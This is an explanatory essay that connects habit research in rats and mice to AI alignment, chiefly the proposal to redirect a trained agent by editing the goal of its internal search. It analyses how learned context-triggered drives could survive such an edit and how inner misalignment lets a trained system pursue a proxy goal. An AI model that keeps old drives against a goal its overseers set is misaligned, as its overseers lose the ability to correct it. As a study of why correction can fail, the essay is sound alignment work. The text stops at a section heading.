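# Habit-like drives in trained agents, and what happens to them when the agent is given a new goal

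## Habits, goal-directed actions and search

People, animals and some trained computer programs can arrive at an action in two ways. They can work out where each option leads and take the one whose result suits them best, or they can respond to the situation as they have learned to respond before. Both methods usually lead to the same action, but they can lead to different ones when something changes. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021) describes a professor who, on the way to his office, heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it has recently closed for renovation. At the barrier he notices his mistake and walks round to another door. The familiar walk had triggered his old route, despite his goal and what he knew about the door.

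The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions comes from the psychology of learning. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because some researchers hope to redirect a trained agent by changing the goal it plans towards. Any behaviour that never depended on that goal could then continue unchanged.

### Two kinds of action

An action is goal-directed if the agent takes it because it expects a result that it currently wants. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, split this into two criteria: the action reflects knowledge of its result, and the result is desirable when the agent chooses. To test the first, an experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal acts, so an animal that pressed a lever to get food now has little reason to keep pressing. To test the second, the experimenter leaves the lever unchanged but makes the food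 undesirable. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, reserve the word "goal-directed" for actions that respond to both changes.

A habit is a learned response to a cue that persists even when the agent no longer wants the outcome. The cue can be a place, another person, an internal state or the previous action in a sequence. *Habits in Dual Process Models*, by Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, describes cinema-goers with a habit of eating popcorn at films. They ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they reported disliking the stale popcorn. Habits are not compulsions, because people can override them given enough motivation and opportunity.

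Kruglanski and Szumowska, the psychologists from whom Wood et al. take the example of the professor, hold that specific goals drive all human action, including habits. On their view, the professor's leftover goal of using the old entrance beat the newer goal. Wood et al. object that nobody could refute this, because a defender can always propose another hidden goal. That objection is fair against the general claim, but experimenters can look for any particular hidden goal, and some have. In one experiment that Wood et al. cite, hungry people who had trained at length to pick carrots kept picking them when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their indirectly measured attitudes to either food. When a new goal fails to change behaviour, the obstacle is a response that no goal supports on Wood et al.'s account, and an old goal that is still active on Kruglanski and Szumowska's.

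### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward, provides concrete models of both kinds of action. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan matched habits to "caching" and goal-directed action to "tree search". A lot of later work starts from this match.

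A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action has been. A standard rule for updating it is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here Q(s,a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s. After acting, the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, where the best available action has the stored value max Q(s′,a′). The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future reward. So r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the square bracket is the difference between that estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of this difference the agent adds to Q(s,a) at each update.

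The rule uses the stored value of the next situation instead of waiting for the final outcome, so learning moves backwards from the reward. Suppose a rat must press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. The first pellet raises the value of entering the tray. The lever press, one step earlier, gains value from tray entry only on later trials.

A planner holds a model of what each action leads to and a separate record of what each result is currently worth, but no such number for the lever. To choose, it predicts the result of each available action, looks up what that result is currently worth and takes the action with the best result. When the reward is several steps away, it chains short predictions into a branching tree of possible futures. This process is search, a computation that generates possible actions or plans, predicts where they lead and picks one by how well it meets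 a goal.

A numerical example shows where the two methods differ. A rat has two levers. The left one yields pellets worth 10 to it, and the right one yields sugar water worth 8. Each press ends the trial, so the update rule adds no value from later states. With α at 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the left lever's cached value is 1 after the first press, 1.9 after the second and about 9.95 after the fiftieth. With enough practice, the two cached values settle at 10 and 8. The rat then eats pellets in another cage with no levers and falls ill, which reduces the pellets' worth to 0.

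| | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values after training | 10 | 8 | Left |
| Cached values after the illness | 10 | 8 | Left |
| Planner after training | 10 | 8 | Left |
| Planner after the illness | 0 | 8 | Right |

The cached values have not changed because the rule updates them only when the rat presses a lever, and it has not pressed one since the illness. The illness cannot change the stored 10 directly, because that number does not record that the reward was pellets. The planner switches levers at once because it still predicts that the left lever yields pellets, and the value it looks up for pellets is now 0. The cached value of the left lever falls only when the rat presses it and gets the worthless food. The first press lowers the value from 10 to 9, the second to 8.1 and the third to 7.29, which is below the other lever's 8.

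Planning would seem to be the better method every time if it took less computation. An agent that has four possible moves at each step and looks ten moves ahead faces more than a million sequences. Daw and colleagues add that errors accumulate over long searches, whereas recalling a stored number takes almost no computation. They propose that the brain uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. In their simulations, the planner's estimates were less uncertain early in training, because it could immediately use each experience to update its estimates for every action. After long practice, the stored values became less uncertain than the planner's estimates for the lever press, but not for the final step into the food tray. Kool et al. (2018) review related work that treats the competition between the methods as a trade-off between their benefits and drawbacks.

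Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that a habit may need only repetition, with no stored value. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that practice joins single actions into sequences, which a goal-directed process then selects as wholes. On their account, once a sequence has started, each step runs without a check on its own outcome. A new goal could then change which sequences an agent starts without changing the steps within them.

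### The outcome devaluation test

Outcome devaluation is an experimental version of the two-lever example. The experimenter trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward unwanted while the animal is away from the lever, and then checks whether the animal still works for it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the common design, in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then eats one of the foods freely until it has had enough. The usual alternative is to pair the food with illness.

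During the test, the lever delivers nothing, so that a rat cannot learn the pellets' new value by pressing it. For example, suppose two rats both choose by cached value, and pellets have become worthless to the first but are still worth 10 to the second, a control. If the lever kept delivering pellets, r in the update rule would be 0 for the first rat and 10 for the control. The first rat's stored value would fall from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1 while the control's stayed at 10, and the first rat would soon press less, just as a planner would. When the lever delivers nothing, r is 0 for both rats and their stored values fall by the same amount. Any difference between the rats must then come from something other than new learning at the lever, and the obvious candidate is a prediction of the unwanted food.

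Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tested the same rats first without sucrose pellets on offer and then with them. Ten of the rats had learned to avoid the pellets after injections that made them ill, and ten had not. The two groups pressed the lever at similar rates when no pellets were on offer. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. If the experimenters had run only the second test, they could have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

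Real rats do not always behave as the cached values in the table predict. Daw and colleagues point out that animals with two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, so a real rat in the two-lever example would probably switch. Insensitivity appears more readily with a single action and a single food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies find no habit even after long training.

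The test is also better at detecting goal-directed action than habit. If devaluation reduces an action, the animal must have used some knowledge of the outcome. If the action continues unchanged, the animal may have a habit, but it may also be confused or still want the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the last possibility matters in people. Earlier studies had fed participants to fullness and found that most kept responding for the food. The new study, with 107 students, used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant losing money. Most of the students responded in a goal-directed way, and those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change were more likely to give habit-like responses.

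A convincing case for a habit therefore requires positive evidence that the cue selects the response. Turner and Balleine found some such evidence. Each of their two levers had its own signal of sound and light, and the rats mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal, even in the test without pellets.

### Networks trained by reward

Many game-playing agents are policy networks, which are neural networks that take in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and give a probability for each action. For example, the network might give 0.7 to up, 0.2 to left and the rest to the other moves. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next.

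A network trained by reward starts with random weights and plays badly. After each stretch of play, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable in similar situations. Over millions of moves, this produces a competent player. Developers then usually freeze the weights, which weakens the comparison with animals. A rat that keeps getting spoiled pellets soon presses the lever less, but a frozen network's weights no longer change. It could therefore keep repeating a response that no longer brings reward for as long as the cue is present, unless training has also taught it to change its behavior when rewards are lower than expected.

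An activation is a number that a network computes while processing a particular input, so activations can change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Networks that process images arrange their activations in channels, each of which is a grid that responds to one kind of pattern across the whole image. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board. Each of the agent's main layers has 32 eight-by-eight channels, or 2,048 activations, and each activation can be traced to a square on the board.

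Researchers can overwrite a network's activations as well as read them, which can change its behaviour without further training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports 11 channels that track the position of the cheese in a maze. When the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere, the network behaved as if the cheese in its own maze had moved. Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same spot made no difference.

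The term "model-free" causes confusion because neuroscience and machine learning use it differently. Neuroscientists often use it for choice by cached value, and so for habit. In machine learning, a model-free agent is one whose designers gave it no explicit model of its world and trained it on reward alone. The label describes how the agent was made, so the trained network may still plan internally. Bush and colleagues found planning in such an agent, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that meets these conditions is carrying out a search, even if its training method is called model-free. Skilful play is weaker evidence of planning, because a large stock of learned rules of thumb can look like foresight.

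### Contextual drives

A contextual drive is a learned tendency, triggered by a cue in the present situation, that pushes an agent towards an action or a nearby object without comparing predicted outcomes. Habits are the best-studied kind. The wider term is useful because identifying a habit requires a test in which the experimenter devalues an outcome, for example by making a rat sick of food pellets. Someone studying a policy network may be able to show that an object on the screen raises the probability of moving towards it, but have no equivalent way to devalue the outcome.

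Like habits, innate reflexes are quick and depend on a cue, but they are not learned. Blinking at a puff of air is an example. Conditioned reflexes are more like habits because they are learned, as when a dog comes to salivate at a bell. However, Balleine and Dezfouli note that devaluing the outcome often weakens conditioned reflexes, while habits persist.

A drive is also easy to confuse with a stored value, which is an estimate rather than a push towards doing something. The estimate can produce the push, as it did at the left lever. But a policy network can turn an observation directly into a probability of acting without storing a value for the action, and a planner can use stored values to evaluate positions beyond the reach of its search. Finding a stored value inside an agent therefore does not establish that the agent has a contextual drive.

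Goal-conditioned reflexes, which are immediate responses that depend on the active goal but involve no looking ahead, are the hardest to tell apart from search. The phrase comes from *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a blog post about an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The post concludes that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, and no long-range reasoning that could be redirected. For example, an agent with such reflexes might step towards the nearest tree whenever its goal is wood and towards the nearest pond whenever its goal is water. Its behaviour would change as soon as its goal did, whereas a contextual drive tied only to the sight of trees would not respond to the new goal. A planner would switch just as quickly. To tell the planner from the reflex, an experimenter has to put the nearest pond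 behind a wall, so that walking straight towards it fails, and see which agent goes round.

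## The proposal to retarget an AI's search, and what it would leave unchanged

If an agent contains a search, changing the goal of that search should change what the agent does. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) bases a proposal for safe AI on this idea, with the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Retargeting means editing an agent's internals to change the goal its search works towards, without retraining the agent.

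In the two-lever example, someone could redirect the planner by changing its record of how much pellets are worth, and its knowledge of the levers would still be accurate. An agent that chooses by cached values has no such record to change.

### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, supposes that people have very good tools for reading and editing a network's internals. He then makes two assumptions about the network. The first is that it has formed a concept of whatever people want to aim it at, which he suggests could be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction). This assumption rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds come to summarise the world with the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis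 with a gas in a box. Collisions between the molecules soon wipe out all usable information about their motion, except for a few quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Any observer who wants to predict the gas, human or alien, has to use those quantities.

The other assumption is that training has produced a general-purpose search, one that can work towards many different goals. If both assumptions hold, the method is to find the concept that stands for the desired target, find the search, and rewire the search to work towards that concept.

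Retargeting is attractive because it would bypass what alignment researchers call the inner alignment problem: a system trained on reward may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. For example, a navigation program trained only on journeys that ended at railway stations might learn to look for stations and ignore the address it is given. Wentworth writes that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because people would set the goal directly. They would still need to solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal.

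He acknowledges several problems with the proposal. People would probably have to write the target in the network's internal language, because the network may not already have a concept for it. They would also have to retarget repeatedly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. He would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Either assumption could also be false, although he suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

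At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the last step of *The Plan*, and Wentworth's research focused on abstraction, which he regards as the main bottleneck. A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that retargeting could aim an AI at human values, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built and may not be natural to an AI with a different design.

Setting the search's goal determines the agent's behaviour only if the search controls that behaviour. A contextual drive bypasses the search, so giving the search a new goal would leave the drive unchanged. The original post does not include this in its list of problems.

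### Whether heuristics belong to one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the important systems would contain a retargetable search. He considers the idea that they would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also argued that training selects strongly for efficient computation, and that a model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and pick the best. But then the result would depend mostly on which plans it generated, and changing the goal used for the final comparison may not help much.

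Wentworth replied that search does not have to mean trying everything. Both men knew A* search, a standard method for finding routes, which extends the most promising partial route first. It ranks each partial route by

f = g + h

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. Computer scientists call h a heuristic. A good one lets the program ignore most of the map. Shah's objection was that h depends heavily on the goal, so anyone who retargets an A* search has to replace the heuristic as well, and it is unclear how they would do that.

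Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics for itself by relaxing the problem. If a maze program ignores the walls, it can estimate the remaining distance as the length of a straight line. For a square at column 2, row 3 and a goal at column 5, row 7, the estimate is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the goal moves to column 2, row 9, the same formula gives 6 without any retraining. He expects trained systems to contain general methods like this one, along with stored heuristics that are specific to an environment but useful for many goals within it.

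Shah then distinguished two designs that they might have been discussing. In the first, the whole AI is a search with a single goal. Training would probably fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal, because the system never pursues another. In the second, the AI calls a search routine when needed, and a separate part of the system formulates the subgoals to pass to it. Shah thought that most of the alignment work would then involve that separate part.

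Wentworth had something like the second design in mind, except that much of the subgoal-setting happens inside the search. A search for how to make tea calls a search for how to boil water, which may call another for how to find the kettle. People would retarget only the "outermost call". If they changed it from tea to coffee, the system could still set itself the subgoal of boiling water. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

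Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether a person's search could be retargeted. Shah expected that someone with full access to an adult's brain could not easily do it. Wentworth expected that they basically could, and pointed to the range of tasks one colleague had taken on in two years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he granted that most people "mostly just operate out of cache" and, when pressed, are unsure what to aim their search at. He predicted that a person whose search had been rewired to one target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human.

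The colleague's tasks are good evidence that people can plan for almost any goal, but weaker evidence that they pursue it single-mindedly. The professor at the closed entrance, for example, had the right goal but still took his old route. If people mostly act from cached habits, a new goal changes their behaviour only when they plan, unless it also makes them plan more often.

### A chess engine with a new aim

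Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* brought up Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Stockfish searches through possible moves but can rarely see to the end of the game, so it scores the positions where its search stops with an evaluation tuned to how likely they are to lead to a win. It can also consult tables of solved endgames. If someone gave it a new aim, such as having as many pawns as possible, the search procedure would still work, but the evaluation would be useless and the tables would need to be recomputed.

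A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen, which improves the chances of winning but leaves one fewer pawn. If this happens within the moves the engine examines, the engine can count the lost pawn under its new goal. If it happens later, the engine relies on the old evaluation, which still gives higher scores to positions where a pawn is about to become a queen. The retargeted engine could therefore keep playing towards a win.

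This does not refute Wentworth's maze example, because the straight-line estimate takes the goal as an input and changes when the goal does, whereas the chess evaluation has winning built into it. Researchers could investigate which kind a trained network contains by changing the goal and checking whether the network's internal estimates change too.

The commenter thought that most tasks would favour the built-in kind. He argued that specialised heuristics multiply a program's speed, so a general method would fall far behind, and that finding equally good heuristics for human values would probably take a separate learning process. Another participant replied that the systems people worry about most are the general ones, which must handle tasks unlike those in training. Such a system might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough, as long as it did not have to compete with many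 unedited rivals.

The chess engine with an outdated evaluation still compares predicted outcomes, but it scores some of them by the wrong standard. A contextual drive produces a response without using any estimates. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both cases the agent keeps doing what served the old goal. New estimates would fix the engine but would not change the contextual drive.

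### Values as learned responses to context

According to shard theory, an agent may not have one goal to replace. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory as an account of how human values form. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they hold that values are influences on decisions, called shards, that are activated by particular contexts. Shards are created by reward. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations then bring those thoughts back more readily, and the person has acquired a shard that influences decisions about friends.

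Only the simplest shards correspond to contextual drives. Turner, commenting on a later post, wrote that some shards steer plans across many situations, and gave "go home" and "make people happy" as examples. Such shards can use predictions about where a plan leads, which contextual drives cannot do.

If the theory also holds for trained AI systems, editing a search's goal would change only one of many influences on the agent's behavior. The others would still activate in their own contexts. Some might use the same search for different goals, and an editor would have to decide which of these uses to redirect. CHAI describes the theory as starting from established ideas in neuroscience, including reinforcement learning. Those ideas make it plausible that reward produces responses tied to context, but they do not establish that human values, or an artificial agent's, consist only of such responses.

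### Whether the planner takes over

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) accepts much of shard theory as a description of an early stage but argues that the stage does not last. His model begins with an agent that has a picture of its surroundings and a collection of heuristics. Unlike the heuristics in A* search, these are rules that recommend an action in response to some feature of the situation, and the agent follows them without any record of why they work. They are close to contextual drives. Each has an activation strength, which helps determine what the agent does when two heuristics conflict. The strengths need not be on a common scale. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first loses every time they conflict.

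At some point the environment becomes too complicated for fixed rules, and training adds a general-purpose planner. Ruthenis argues that training would not simply aim this planner at the reward and disconnect the heuristics, because they contain know-how that the agent's picture of the world lacks, and losing it would make the agent worse. He expects the heuristics to control the planner at first, and he describes three forms of interference:

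- They can set the planner's problem, as when pain makes a person think only about stopping the pain.
- They can disturb the planning itself, as when someone flinches from any plan that involves a thing they fear.
- They can override the result, as when a person staggers back from a sudden threat.

The planner then gradually gains control by working out what the heuristics are for. Ruthenis gives the example of a camper in a forest who hears crunching noises at night and immediately becomes alert. The camper then realises that this response protects against ambush. With "avoid ambush" as an explicit goal, the camper can plan ahead, for instance by not camping beside a noisy waterfall, and can override the response in a forest that has no predators. In Ruthenis's model, a capable agent repeats this process, merging many small goals into broader ones, until the planner sets most of its own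 problems.

Ruthenis goes beyond Wentworth's three steps. He would train an AI until the planner forms, find a way to tell the heuristics apart from the planner and its knowledge, and delete all the heuristics before connecting the planner to a new target. The AI would lose some ability, which he expects the planner to rebuild. He also thinks the timing matters, because an AI that had merged its goals by itself would already be too capable to edit safely. He believes planners eventually overcome heuristics, but he does not rely on a newly retargeted planner to overcome the existing ones.

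Turner praises *Value Formation* in his comments but rejects its ending. He sees no reason why heuristics should "lose control" to the planner. He thinks the planner probably grows out of machinery that heuristics share, in which case broader shards may keep directing it. He also distrusts arguments that infer what an agent will be like from what training would favour. And he asks why a shard that values humans would support a plan in which people die just because the plan follows from some merged goal.

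Ruthenis answered that varied training favours a planner with explicit goals. For example, someone who has worked out that their society's customs exist to make people happy can find out what does so in another society, while someone who has learned only the customs will misjudge it. But in reply to another commenter, he conceded that merging can stop early, since some people distrust abstract moral arguments and refuse to let them override their particular commitments.

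Both sides argue mainly from introspection and from expectations about training, and neither offers an experiment. They disagree about the final stage but agree on much about the stage before it. Either side can accept that an agent might have a planner and a set of heuristics that both affect its behavior, and an imposed target could fail in such an agent.

### How a drive can defeat an imposed target

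The simplest conflict occurs at the moment of action. The search has the new goal and selects the right move, but a stronger drive toward a different move overrides it. Ruthenis's example is staggering back from a threat.

A made-up example shows how much the strength of the drive matters. An agent at a junction can take a new path, which leads to the imposed target, or an old path. The planner adds 2 to the new path's score, and a drive triggered by a nearby cue adds d to the old path's score. The agent converts scores into probabilities in the way that many policy networks do, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

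P(new path) = e² / (e² + e^d)

If d is 3, the chance that the agent follows the target at one junction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09), or about 27%. The chance that it does so at three such junctions in a row is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 2%.

| Strength of the drive (d) | Follows the target at one junction | Follows it at three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cue) | 88% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 55% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% |

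The calculation assumes that the planner and the drive each add a fixed amount to the scores, whatever the other is doing, and that each junction is independent of the last. In a real agent, a strong cue might shut out the planner, or an active plan might suppress the drive. If the scores do add, raising the planner's contribution from 2 to 5 brings the chance that the agent follows the plan at a strong cue back up to 88%.

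**Deciding which plans the planner considers.** A stronger push achieves nothing if the planner never considers the right plan. Shah saw this danger in a system that generates a handful of plans and picks the best. It may also affect people, whose cached values seem to influence which options come to mind. Suppose a planner draws ten candidate plans at random, and old drives have shaped the source so much that only 1% of its plans would reach the new target. The chance that at least one of the ten would reach it is 1 − 0.99^10, a little under 10%. If 20% of the source's plans would reach the target, the chance is 89%. A planner that drew a thousand candidates would almost certainly find a suitable plan even at 1%, so the problem is worst for agents that search least.

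A drive can also determine an unimportant choice and so change which cues the agent meets next. In the table, a drive of 0.5 diverts the agent only 18% of the time. But if the diversion leads into a corridor where the agent must resist three strong cues to get back, its chance of returning is 2%. No single response looks like a serious failure, because the damage comes from the order of the situations. An experimenter who tested each junction separately could record a weak drive at the first one and miss that the diversion leads to stronger cues.

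Each of these conflicts needs a different measurement. If researchers can read an agent's plan, they will see a right plan followed by a wrong action when the planner is outvoted, and a wrong plan when the planner is given bad candidates. To detect steering, they can place the agent beyond the first cue and see whether it reaches the target. An agent may have more than one of these problems. For example, the maze agent whose cheese channels researchers overwrote is drawn to a corner as well as to cheese, and a pull like that could both decide a move and lead the agent somewhere new.

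### When a planner could work around a drive

A planner does not have to overcome a drive if it can avoid the cue, as people do when they keep sweets out of the house. Suppose the agent in the example can choose between a short route with three strong cues, which it gets through 2% of the time, and a longer route with three junctions and no cues, which it gets through 68% of the time. A planner that knew these rates would take the longer route, but one that assumed it would carry out its own plans would choose the short route because of its length.

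So the planner needs a model of the agent that includes the drives. In his comments on *Value Formation*, Turner describes how such a model might develop. An agent that learns to predict its own future observations and internal states would also learn to predict when its heuristics will fire. For example, an agent that plans to leave the grocery shop directly would not be surprised to find itself staring at the donuts. Ruthenis suggests that a planner could also test its heuristics deliberately, by imagining a situation and observing which ones fire.

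A model of this kind helps only if the agent has another route and thinks of it before it meets the cue. The drive must also not stop the agent from considering that route. A drive that steers the planner away from thinking about a subject could prevent it from planning around the drive itself.

Ruthenis points out that heuristics in a frozen network, unlike human ones, cannot learn new occasions on which to interfere, so a planner that had once understood them could keep relying on what it knew. But the agent has to acquire that understanding first, and during training it had little reason to learn whether the drives or the original goal produced its actions, because both mostly recommended the same ones. A planner given a new goal may then expect all its behaviour to follow that goal, including behaviour that a cue had been producing all along.

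## Rats and mice that keep working for food they no longer want

Devaluing a food is the closest that animal research comes to retargeting an agent, because it changes what the animal wants and leaves its training in place. Some rats and mice then act on their new preferences, while others keep working for the food, depending largely on their training. Researchers can also silence small parts of a rodent's brain to investigate whether an animal that keeps pressing a lever has forgotten what the lever produces or knows and presses anyway.

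### How training produces a habit

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for one group and the free food for the control group. When the experimenters returned the lever, which no longer delivered food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had fallen ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the difference had to come from a link between pressing and the particular food it had produced.

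Earlier attempts to show this had failed. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, list three, including one by Adams. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes Adams's 1980 experiment. The rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets over five days. In the first session every press earned a pellet, and in the next four, each half an hour long, a pellet became available about once a minute. Rats that were then given an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats that weren't, as long as the lever delivered nothing. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less, so they had come to dislike the food.

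In 1982 Adams reported an experiment that varied how much rats were trained to press a lever for food. Smith and Graybiel (2014) recount in *Investigating habits* that rats that had only recently learned to press the lever did so less once the food was devalued, while rats that had kept practising long after learning it went on pressing. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing this effect of extra training in people.

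The reward schedule also matters. The failed studies had all used interval schedules, on which a reward becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of being rewarded. Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules in 1983, matching them on the chance that a press would be rewarded in one comparison and on rewards per minute in the other. In both, devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained on ratio schedules but not in those trained on interval schedules.

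Dickinson's explanation, from 1985, is that an animal learns what its action produces from the correlation between how fast it acts and how fast rewards arrive. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate Y rises in proportion to the response rate B:

Y = nB

Here n is the chance that a press pays. On an interval schedule the reward rate levels off, and a widely used formula for this is:

Y = B / (tB + a)

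Here t is the average interval, and a depends on the experimental conditions. Suppose n is 1/6, t is half a minute and a is 1. A rat that presses 10 times a minute earns about 1.67 rewards a minute on either schedule. If it doubles its pressing to 20, it earns 3.33 on the ratio schedule but only 1.82 on the interval schedule, where the gain is just 9%. A rat on the interval schedule therefore has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more food.

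Long practice could have a similar effect, because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely experiences what happens when the rate changes. Nelson's experiments fit this account. His rats formed habits as their pressing became stable, and they became sensitive to devaluation again when he changed the schedule or the size of the reward after extensive training. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson that also fits. Rats trained on two levers for two different foods, both on interval schedules, responded to devaluation even when the test offered only one lever, while rats with matched training on a single lever did not. A rat that moves between two levers keeps changing how often it presses each one, which would preserve the correlation.

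These results show that repetition alone is a poor guide to whether an animal has a habit. Two rats that have pressed a lever equally often for the same food can differ in whether they still take the food's value into account.

### Separate brain regions for the two kinds of control

The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Its upper part has an outer region, the dorsolateral striatum, and an inner one, the dorsomedial striatum. Henry Yin and colleagues damaged or inactivated each region in rats. According to Smith and Graybiel's review, rats without a working dorsolateral striatum respond to devaluation even after training that would normally have produced a habit. Rats without a working dorsomedial striatum behave habitually when they would normally be goal-directed. A general change, such as a weaker appetite or a poorer memory, might explain one result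 but could hardly explain both.

*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), by Killcross and Coutureau, reports a similar division near the front of the brain. After a little training, rats normally work less for a food once it has been devalued, but after a lot of training they don't. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex still worked less for the devalued food after extensive training, while those with damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex kept working for it even after a little training. The prelimbic result may mean that a habit had already begun to form in the normal rats, but goal-directed control was hiding it. If so, an agent can pass a test for goal-directed action while already having a drive that would take over if its planning failed.

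The infralimbic and prelimbic cortices may also compete directly. *Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry* (Riga, Matos and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which stimulating infralimbic cells reduced prelimbic activity.

Damaging the region before training can't show whether the animal needs it to form a habit or only to act on one. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by silencing the dorsolateral striatum only during the tests. The mice, whose heads were held still, pressed a lever for a diluted chocolate or vanilla nutritional drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds and the other spent seven.

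Before each test, a mouse drank freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour it had worked for and on another day the other flavour. It was therefore equally full both times, but had had enough of the lever's flavour on only one of them. The researchers then counted presses for ten minutes without rewards and calculated an index:

Devaluation index = presses when devalued / (presses when devalued + presses when valued)

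The score is the share of a mouse's presses that it makes after drinking its own flavour. A mouse that presses 20 times after its own flavour and 60 times after the other scores 0.25, and one that presses equally after both scores 0.5. Mice with two days of interval training pressed less after drinking their own flavour, while those with seven days pressed about equally after both.

The researchers also reversed the effect of pressing. A drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse could collect 180 drinks in the hour-long session by never pressing, but would get none if it pressed at least once every 20 seconds. The mice with longer training pressed more and earned fewer drinks. They still pressed at high rates the next day, in a test without drinks.

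The researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum with a virus that makes neurons go quiet in response to a particular drug. Every mouse in this part of the study received the drug, but only some had the virus. Overtrained mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour and learned to hold back when pressing delayed the drink, while overtrained controls did neither. Because the silencing happened only at test, the mice must already have known which flavour the lever produced. Long training had left that knowledge intact but stopped it from controlling the lever press. A trained agent could fail in the same way even if its model were accurate and its search correctly retargeted to the new goal.

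Seven days is not a general threshold, since Adams's rats in 1980 already seemed habitual after a total of five days of training. The mice trained for two days were also on an interval schedule and stayed goal-directed.

The same animal can even have a habit at one lever and not at another. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding by Infralimbic Cortex*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) gave mice one lever on a ratio schedule and another on an interval schedule, and the mice pressed both at similar rates. When sugar began to arrive regardless of pressing, after extended training, the mice reduced their pressing more at the ratio lever than at the interval lever. In other mice, silencing the infralimbic cortex for half a second at each press restored sensitivity to this change at the interval lever. A habit can therefore belong to a situation rather than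 to the whole animal, as in the definition of a contextual drive.

### An old habit underneath a new one

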